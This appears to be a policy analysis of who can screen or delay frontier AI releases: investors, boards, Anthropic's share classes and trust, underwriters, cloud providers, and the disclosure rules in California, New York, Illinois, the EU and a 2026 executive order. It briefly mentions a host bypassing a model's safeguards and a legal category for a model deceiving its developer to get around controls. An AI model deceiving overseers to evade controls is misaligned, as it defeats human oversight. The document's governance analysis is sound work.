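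### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. OpenAI was then purely a non-profit, so Open Philanthropy received no shares. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It hoped to influence how OpenAI approached safety and governance.

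OpenAI has said it received about $130 million in donations as a non-profit, so this grant supplied nearly a quarter of the total. The board seat gave Karnofsky a vote and access to managers, which grantmakers don't usually get. But he was one of several directors, and the grant is not known to have included a right to approve models.

While Karnofsky was a director, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, and in 2020 it offered GPT-3 through a controlled service instead of publishing the weights. OpenAI cited the risk of misuse to explain its caution over GPT-2 and did not mention a funder's request. Karnofsky may have supported that decision, but the documented influence is over OpenAI's governance.

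Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked there, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Such ties may help a funder hear about problems early, but they can also make it reluctant to confront the people it funds.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, over thirty times Open Philanthropy's whole grant, so Open Philanthropy could not have held back a later model by refusing to renew its support. Karnofsky kept his board seat until 2021, after the three-year grant had ended. A funder that wants lasting influence is therefore better off with a board seat than with conditions on a grant, though a seat does not give it a veto.

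### Investors and Sam Altman's return

OpenAI's investors could not appoint or remove its directors in November 2023, because a non-profit board controlled the company. The board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that he returned four days later after an employee revolt and "huge pressure from investors". Most of the directors who had removed him then left.

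The venture firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy shares from OpenAI's employees at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Press reports at the time said Altman's dismissal had put the purchase in doubt. Employees therefore had a financial reason to want him back, in addition to any personal loyalty. Nearly all of them threatened to accept Microsoft's offer of jobs.

The investors' influence is hard to separate from the employees'. A venture fund could withhold money from OpenAI, but it could not have put several hundred researchers to work the following week, as Microsoft could. Microsoft's offer therefore probably gave the employees' threat more force than the other investors' complaints did.

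The pressure changed OpenAI's leadership but not the release of any particular model. Stokel-Walker notes that WilmerHale's review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust. The pressure may still have affected releases indirectly, because a director who later considered stopping a profitable model against Altman's wishes would have known how quickly investors and staff had reversed the board's last major decision.

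### Investor pressure during the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and in late February 2026 the government threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk. By then, Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 investors, half of it in the previous month, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026).

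The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and talked to other investors about ways to resolve the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) also reported that some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration. They wanted to prevent a ban on the use of Claude by all Pentagon contractors, because business customers supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. The Pentagon contract itself was worth only about $200 million, or roughly 1% of annual revenue, according to figures Mathews cites.

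Some investors told Reuters that Amodei had needlessly antagonised officials, while others thought he could not give way without alienating employees and customers who admired his stance. Mathews found a similar split between Jacques Tohme of the investment firm Amerocap, who disagreed with Anthropic's position, and Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital, who thought Amodei was right even if his stance cost the company money.

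Few of Anthropic's investors spoke publicly at the height of its dispute with the Pentagon. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that one investor said speaking up might make matters worse, and another said Anthropic had asked them to keep quiet. Their public silence is therefore poor evidence of what they said to Amodei in private.

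This is the clearest case of venture investors trying to influence a frontier developer's conduct, and it was about a contract. Accepting the Pentagon's terms would have let the military use Anthropic's models in more ways, but it would not have changed their release dates. The investors seem to have had little success, since Anthropic kept its restrictions and the government went ahead with the label. The investors had just given the company about $30 billion, so they probably had less to threaten it with.

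### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic gave its founders extra votes partly to protect them from outside shareholders, as The Information reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* before the S-1 became public. The S-1 describes five classes of shares (A, E, F, N and T). Lichtenberg (2026) explains how these classes divide the votes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

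Members of the public buy Anthropic's Class A shares, which carry one vote each. However many exist, they hold only 49.9% of the votes on general matters in total. A single Class F share carries the other 50.1%, and a company whose members are the seven founders owns it. A majority of the founders decides how to vote that share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four founders can outvote all other shareholders combined on those matters.

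The voting power of Anthropic's founders is much larger than their financial stake. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly 1.7 billion. Lichtenberg puts another holding, of 846.8 million shares, at about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. The founders would then own about a tenth of the company while controlling just over half of the general votes.

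If the founders don't reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so outside shareholders can have the deciding vote. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The trust can have five trustees, who must have no financial interest in the company, and it had four when Anthropic filed. The founders elect the other three directors with their 50.1% of the vote.

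| Group | Formal power | What it could do about a release |
|---|---|---|
| Public shareholders (Class A) | 49.9% of general votes | Propose or support a resolution, which the founders can defeat |
| Founders (Class F) | 50.1% of general votes and control of three board seats | Defeat a resolution, and influence the decision as managers |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Control of four board seats | Replace directors who refuse to stop or allow a release |
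| Other employees (Class E) | Votes on limited matters | Affect a dispute over the governance rules |
| Strategic partners (Class N) | No general votes | Nothing by voting |

A pension fund that wanted Anthropic to release a model that the company's managers were holding back, or to stop a release, could not win a shareholder vote against the founders or replace any director without their support or the trust's. It might sue, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware law lets large enough shareholders sue over that balance, but it strongly protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest.

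The trust has a better chance, but it can't order Anthropic to withhold a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They also can't dismiss the chief executive directly. They would have to persuade or replace the four directors they chose, and that majority would then have to instruct management to withhold the model. This could work for a model still months from launch, but it would probably take too long in launch week.

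The founders may also be able to overrule the trust. Zvi concludes from a close reading of the S-1 that they can do so with the support of employees, who hold Class E shares. This would be separate from an ordinary shareholder vote. The trust would then be a weaker check on the founders than its four board seats suggest, because it could lose its power in a dispute over a model that both the founders and the staff wanted to release.

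The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. It is still unclear who makes the final decision on a release. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on such questions.

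OpenAI has a clearer arrangement. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the safety committee of its non-profit foundation can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This gives a charity a formal veto, but the charity is part of OpenAI's own governance and controls the company. It also owns 26% of the business, so it has a large financial interest in new products. Stokel-Walker quotes the tax scholar Ellen Aprill, who worries that directors who sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company may be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

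### What underwriters have to investigate

An underwriter is a bank that helps a company sell shares to the public, usually by buying and reselling them. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley were expected to be considered for the main roles in Anthropic's and OpenAI's share sales. Banks in these roles examine a company closely because they can be liable under US law if its registration statement misleads investors.

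Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of a security sue if its registration statement contained an important falsehood or was misleading because it left out a fact. Buyers do not have to prove intent to deceive, and the company has almost no defence, even if it made an honest mistake. An underwriter can defend itself by showing that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was true. For audited accounts and other parts that rely on a named expert, it generally needs to show only that it had no good reason to doubt them.

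Underwriters and their lawyers therefore question managers, read major contracts and board minutes, and compare the company's claims with its records. They also obtain letters from its auditors about the financial figures. In 1968 a federal court held the underwriters of BarChris, a company that built bowling alleys, liable because they had relied on managers' answers without checking them properly.

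An underwriter's liability under Section 11 can far exceed its fee, reaching the full price of the shares it sold to the public. In a hypothetical sale, a bank that sold $5 billion of shares for a 1% fee would earn $50 million and could owe up to $5 billion. This gives the bank a strong reason to check the prospectus for false statements, but the liability does not cover harm that an AI model does to the public.

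Risks fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also warns that it might develop new models too quickly to evaluate and safeguard them properly. An underwriter has to ask whether these warnings are accurate and complete. If they are, it can sell the shares even though the company has admitted that its products might be extremely dangerous.

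The underwriter's investigation can still involve safety. If Anthropic claimed to test every model for its ability to help make weapons, a careful underwriter would ask to see the test records. Finding that Anthropic had skipped some tests could delay the share sale or force the company to correct the claim. The underwriter would not have to decide whether the tests were difficult enough or whether Anthropic should release a model that had passed them.

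Section 11 also applies to the registration statement as it stood when it took effect, so it does not require underwriters to examine each new model afterward. They would have to investigate again if the company sold more shares. A bank that refused to go ahead with a share sale could deprive a developer of new money. But Anthropic already had ample cash before its sale, so it could have launched a model without the banks' approval.

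An insurer would have a better reason to examine the models themselves, because if it covered Anthropic's liability for an AI-assisted attack, it would have to pay even if Anthropic had described the danger truthfully. Anthropic warned in the S-1 that any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe. Insurers cannot screen models effectively if they don't know how to price the risk or can cover only a small part of it.

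### Pressure to delay and pressure to release

Financial investors can have good reasons to want a release delayed, because a harmful one could drive away business customers, bring lawsuits or provoke the government into restricting the model. Some investors' support for Anthropic against the Pentagon shows that they will accept a commercial loss for a principle, or that they think standing by it will eventually be profitable.

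The pressure to release is usually more immediate. Zvi called Anthropic's 45% revenue growth over three months disappointing and linked it to a period when its models had fallen behind competitors'. He expected a recovery after the release of Claude Opus 5.5. Investors who think this way can see the revenue a company loses by holding back a good model, but nobody can easily measure the harm it has avoided. Google's right to tie part of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets adds to this pressure.

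An investor might prefer risking an accident to delaying a release, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fund's stake in a developer is worth $1 billion, and a two-month delay for more testing would reduce its value by 2%, or $20 million. Releasing the model at once carries a 1% chance of an accident that would halve the stake's value, an expected loss of $5 million. The fund would oppose the delay unless it thought the chance of an accident was above 4%. Its decision would be the same whether the accident cost the public $1 billion or $100 billion.

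An investor that owns a small part of almost every listed company has more reason than a venture fund to want dangerous models delayed. If an AI-assisted attack did $100 billion of damage spread evenly across the world's listed companies, Norway's sovereign wealth fund would lose about $1.5 billion, whether or not it had invested in the developer. But the fund would still have little power at Anthropic, because buying Class A shares would not let it outvote the founders.

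Anthropic has told investors to expect some decisions against their financial interests. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reported that the company warned its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some investors may therefore pay less for the shares. A lower price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money by selling shares, but would not force the company to release a model it wanted to withhold.

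None of these episodes shows a purely financial investor, an underwriter or a philanthropic funder blocking the release of a frontier model. Such a case may exist without being public, since a fund could object in a private meeting or refuse to invest without giving a reason.

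## What regulators and outsiders can see

Most of what the public knows about private screening comes from journalists, witnesses and company announcements. Several recent laws require developers to report on their models, which could reveal more, but these laws mainly cover the developer's own tests and harm that has already happened. They usually don't require a cloud provider that finds a dangerous fault before a release to tell anyone.

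### What California, New York, Illinois and the EU require

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys such a model. If the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which "third-party evaluators" were involved. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage.

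SB 53 doesn't define third-party evaluators or require them to be financially independent, so an investor or cloud provider might count as one. In 2025, OpenAI had already reported a review by Microsoft, which is both an investor in OpenAI and a cloud provider to it. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 said that more than 70 experts from Microsoft had spent several weeks attacking successive versions of the model, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list by the blogger miclchen. An AI model compiled the list and a person only spot-checked it, so some details may be wrong.

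A similar entry could satisfy SB 53 without revealing whether Microsoft had asked for changes. If Microsoft had tested the model only for its own purposes, OpenAI would not have to mention the tests, because the transparency report covers only assessments under the developer's own safety framework.

Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, unless the third party's main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Giving a model to a cloud provider's testers therefore does not require a transparency report, but a partner-first release like Project Glasswing seems to, since the partners used the model on their own software.

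California also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most incidents count only if someone has died or been hurt, or if a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided that this clearly raises catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. A jailbreak that a cloud provider finds before anyone is hurt would not normally have to be reported.

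Any member of the public can also report an incident, so presumably a cloud provider could. The office must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review anyone else's. The developers' reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymised totals.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies most of California's rules but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred.

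The RAISE Act also requires large developers to disclose some of their owners. A privately held developer must tell the state who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer has to name only those who own 50% or more. OpenAI would therefore have to name Microsoft if it is still private when it files. Anthropic was publicly traded by 20 November 2026, so it would not have to name Amazon or Google.

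Illinois' SB 315 takes effect on the same day. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of large developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits start in 2028, and the law contains detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. An auditor might find a partner's warning in the developer's files. But the audit concerns the developer's compliance, so the auditor would have little reason to report the warning unless the developer's response to it broke the law or the developer's own framework.

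The EU differs in relying more on reports to regulators than on publication, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice also give the office a detailed report on each model by the time it enters the EU market. They include any available reports from independent outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. An investor with billions of dollars in the developer is hardly independent, so its findings might reach the office only if the developer included them or officials asked for them.

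According to miclchen, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the code. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, which meets that standard. Britain's AI Security Institute had only three business days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of that model because it would have needed much more time. Outsiders can make this comparison because developers and evaluators published the dates. Cloud providers rarely publish equivalent information about their own tests.

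| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since August 2025 for new general-purpose models | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Report on a new model | To the AI Office, by the time it enters the EU market | To the public, by deployment | To the public, by deployment | To the public, by deployment |
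| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | AI Office and national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general |
| Findings by an investor, host or partner | Covered if they reveal a serious incident, the developer includes them or officials request them | Covered if they form part of the developer's assessment or reveal an incident | Same as California | Same as California, and an auditor might find others |

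### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The government's review would therefore come before partner access as well as public release.

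Press accounts have been unclear on this point. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the 30 days as coming before public release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) follows the order's wording and adds that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry had wanted only 14.

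The timing of the review determines whether officials can learn from the partners. The first Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the public got a model of the same class on 9 June. Under the order's timetable, a full 30-day review before partner access would have run from 8 March to 7 April, ending before the partners started work. A review before public release would have run from 10 May to 9 June, and officials could have asked the partners what they had found. The order does not require a developer to pass on what partners find after the review.

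The order also doesn't specify whether a cloud provider preparing to host a model counts as a trusted partner. If the provider counts, officials who use the full 30 days would see the model before the provider does. If not, Amazon or Microsoft could have tested the model before the government's review begins, and the order would not require either to share its results.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers and the government may also choose the first partners together, as they did less formally with GPT-5.6. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

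### The framework that the White House did not publish

The White House said it had met the 1 August deadline for its AI framework, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, officials discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others.

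*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the rulebook's contents, based on other reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The rulebook reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Under these rules, developers should submit models that are nearly ready for launch. The government would hold them in secure facilities, log access in detail and limit employees' access to them. If that limit applies to the developer's own employees, companies might have to stop using a model internally during the review.

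The administration gave no clear reason for the secrecy. Forlini could not tell whether it was protecting national security or avoiding outside comment. There is a good reason to keep the test itself classified, since publishing it would show attackers which abilities worried officials most and let developers train their models to pass. But this does not justify hiding which officials conduct the review, what developers must submit, or how they can challenge a decision.

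*The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House showed the framework to a selected group of technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source ones. On 9 September, 28 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent the president a letter asking for the framework to be published. They argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models, but accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts.

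The framework seems to exclude open-weight models, which could help their developers by sparing them a review. But Nolan found that some of these developers feared customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. If a cloud provider also began listing only models that had passed the federal review, open-weight developers could lose a release channel even though the government had never rejected their models.

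### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, signs separate agreements with developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) cites an announcement of 5 May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to national security testing. OpenAI and Anthropic reached similar agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. These agreements can give officials their own test results to compare with the developer's claims.

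No known term of Microsoft's agreement requires it to share with CAISI what it finds in models it hosts, such as xAI's Grok 4. The same letter recommends that the government review developers instead of individual models, because a system's abilities also depend on its computing power and the software around the model. A cloud provider often supplies both, so by that reasoning the review should also cover the provider.

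### The position in December 2026

In early December 2026, state and EU rules covered developers' own reports, but none specifically required private gatekeepers to disclose their reviews. The New York and Illinois laws were weeks from taking effect. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the August framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and the White House is not known to have published it since.

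In late September, the administration obtained a second set of voluntary promises when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. EdexLive's *Washington voluntary safety pact leaves tech giants to police their own superintelligence* describes a one-page document without enforceable federal requirements. The accord calls for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to check that the company fixes any problems.

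Officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January. The announced milestones don't mention findings by investors, hosts or partners. Microsoft and Amazon, which conducted the best-documented private reviews, are not among the signatories.

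### How long the known cases stayed hidden

The table uses the dates established for each case and treats the two Azure reviews separately. The last column gives the time until the public learned the main fact, which often happened well before anyone published the details.

| Case | Screening | Officials knew | Public knew | How it came out | Delay until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
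| GPT-4 test in India | Test in November 2022, with board approval only later | Not established | June 2024 | Press, then Microsoft's admission and, in 2026, court testimony | About 19 months |
| DeepSeek R1 on Azure | Between 20 and 29 January 2025 | No separate notice known | 29 January 2025 | Company post, without test results | At most 9 days |
| Grok 4 on Azure | Probably after launch on 9 July 2025 | No separate notice known | Summer 2025 | Press, from unnamed sources | At most about 11 weeks, if testing began after launch |
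| Amazon's report on Fable 5 | Probably 9 to 11 June 2026 | 11 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Anthropic's post about the government order, then press | 1 to 3 days |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Officials saw the model from about late May 2026, and customers from 26 June | From about late May 2026 | By 26 June 2026 | Press and company post | About a month after officials first saw the model |

None of these reviews first became public through a regulatory filing. The public learned of Amazon's report quickly because the government's order made Anthropic switch off a popular product. The Indian test had no such visible result, and sworn testimony about the missed review came about three and a half years later.

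The GPT-5.6 preview itself was short. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, 13 days after the first customers got it.

The table includes only reviews that became public, so its delays can't be used to estimate a typical delay. If a cloud provider privately rejected a model in 2023 and never disclosed it, that delay is already about three years and still growing. An average of the known cases would leave out such cases and make private screening seem more visible than it is.

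### Which rule would have revealed each case

California's law would probably not have covered Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, even if it had been in force in 2022. GPT-4's training took around 2 × 10^25 operations by outside estimates, a fifth of the state's threshold. That would probably have exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the test took place outside the EU.

If California's threshold had been lower, OpenAI might have had to publish a transparency report when it gave Microsoft GPT-4 for use in Bing. The public would then have learned about the model months before its announcement in March 2023, but the report would not have had to mention the missed review. Illinois' audit could have revealed the missed review if OpenAI had made the joint board's approval part of its own safety framework. A yearly audit might have found the breach within about a year, instead of the 19 months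 it took.

None of the four laws would have required Microsoft to disclose its tests of R1 and Grok 4 to the models' developers, officials or the public. Their duties apply to the company that developed the model, and Microsoft developed neither. DeepSeek and xAI could not have reported results that Microsoft did not share with them. If the Grok 4 results were as troubling as reported, people using the model through X had as much reason to hear about them as Azure's customers did.

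SB 53 was already in force when Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. But nobody had been hurt, so the bypass was not a critical safety incident under the law, and Amazon appears to have found it after Anthropic's transparency report was due. Anthropic added a new classifier before it restored the model on 1 July. The law requires another report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, but it is unclear whether adding a classifier counts as a substantial modification.

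In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic's defence relied on comparisons with other AI models. But California's law excludes risks from information that people could get in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", so other AI models do not qualify.

The executive order would not have helped much either. It was nine days old when Andy Jassy spoke to officials, and the framework was not due for another seven weeks. Even with a complete framework, the official review would have ended before partners got the model, so it could not have included what Amazon found after the public launch.

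SB 53 seems to cover the GPT-5.6 preview, because the first customers received the model for use. If so, OpenAI would have had to publish a transparency report by 26 June listing any generally applicable restrictions on the model's use. It would not have had to name the customers or disclose that officials approved each one.

### Reasons for confidentiality and for disclosure

Disclosing a jailbreak or software vulnerability before anyone can fix it helps attackers. This is a good reason to delay disclosure, but the delay doesn't have to be permanent. Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a classifier against Amazon's technique 20 days after Jassy's call. California's legislature justified its public-records exemption on the grounds that reports "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". But the exemption has no end date, so it still applies after the developer has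 fixed the problem.

A cloud provider's report may also contain trade secrets, such as details of the model's design or the provider's security systems. California lets developers remove trade secrets from their published documents, but they must describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A similar rule for private screening would let officials check later whether a company had used secrecy to hide an embarrassing result.

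Candour between developers and their partners is harder to protect, because a developer may give a partner less access if every problem the partner finds will reach competitors and customers. The partner may also avoid looking for problems if finding one creates a duty to report it. Nobody seems to have measured how often either happens with AI models. Secrecy can also reduce candour, because a host that profits from a model can approve it without outsiders knowing that it ignored its own testers.

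Publishing more information would not show whether it was accurate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes an expert report for California's governor, which warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and cited tobacco companies as an example of an industry that had distorted public knowledge. Readers of a one-line statement that Microsoft had reviewed a model would likewise not know how thorough the review was.

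The arguments for secrecy mostly concern what the reviewer found and how. They are much weaker for who reviewed the model, when, whether the reviewer asked for a change or delay, and what the reviewer stood to gain. Publishing these facts would rarely help an attacker. Publishing them for Bing would have let the public ask about the Indian test without learning how to make Bing misbehave.

### Possible remedies

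A delayed-publication rule would require a company to disclose a private review after a fixed time, such as the 90 days often used for software flaws. For the Indian test, that period would have ended in February 2023, around the time Microsoft launched Bing Chat and about 16 months before the allegation appeared. For Amazon's report on Fable 5, it would have ended on 9 September 2026, long after the public knew. A 90-day rule is therefore most useful for cases that neither a government order nor a press report has made public.

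The rule would also have to cover missed reviews. If it covered only completed reviews, Microsoft could have complied in November 2022 by publishing nothing, because the board had not reviewed the test. Requiring companies to disclose when a model reaches users without an expected review would fix this, but they might respond by promising fewer reviews.

Confidential notice to a regulator would be faster. A host that found a serious flaw might have 72 hours to tell both the developer and a technical agency such as CAISI. Amazon reached officials sooner than that, but it went to the White House and the Treasury. CAISI's testers could have checked whether weaker models found the same flaws before other officials decided what to do. But the public would still depend on the agency, which might, for example, keep a notice about Grok 4 secret to avoid a dispute with xAI or Microsoft.

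A conflict-of-interest statement would list the reviewer's shares in the developer, its income from the model and any competing products. Preparing one would take little work, because large companies already track most of the information. Such a statement would have shown that Amazon had reasons both to protect Fable 5 and to warn about it. But it is useful only if the public knows a review took place. Illinois already screens auditors for conflicts, and New York's ownership list could help officials check part of a gatekeeper's statement.

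In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who would work inside the developer for longer than a normal test. They might notice engineers changing a model after a partner's complaint, and could say whether the change worked. But the access OpenAI has described is not known to include correspondence with investors or cloud providers, so evaluators could see that a safeguard had changed without learning who had asked for the change.

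Evaluators embedded at a developer would see only the developer's side. Evaluators inside OpenAI could not have found out about Microsoft's tests of Grok 4, and evaluators inside xAI might not have either unless Microsoft had shared the results. Embedding evaluators at the largest cloud providers would cover more developers, but those providers would probably resist, because the evaluators could learn the secrets of several competing companies.

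New York may be able to try some of these remedies without a new law. The RAISE Act lets the state's new AI office consider further requirements for reporting and publication. The office could ask developers to report serious findings that investors, hosts and partners send them, and to publish the reviewer's name and financial interests after a delay. It would have a weaker legal basis for requiring the same of a cloud provider that had not developed the model, because the Act's duties and penalties mainly apply to developers.
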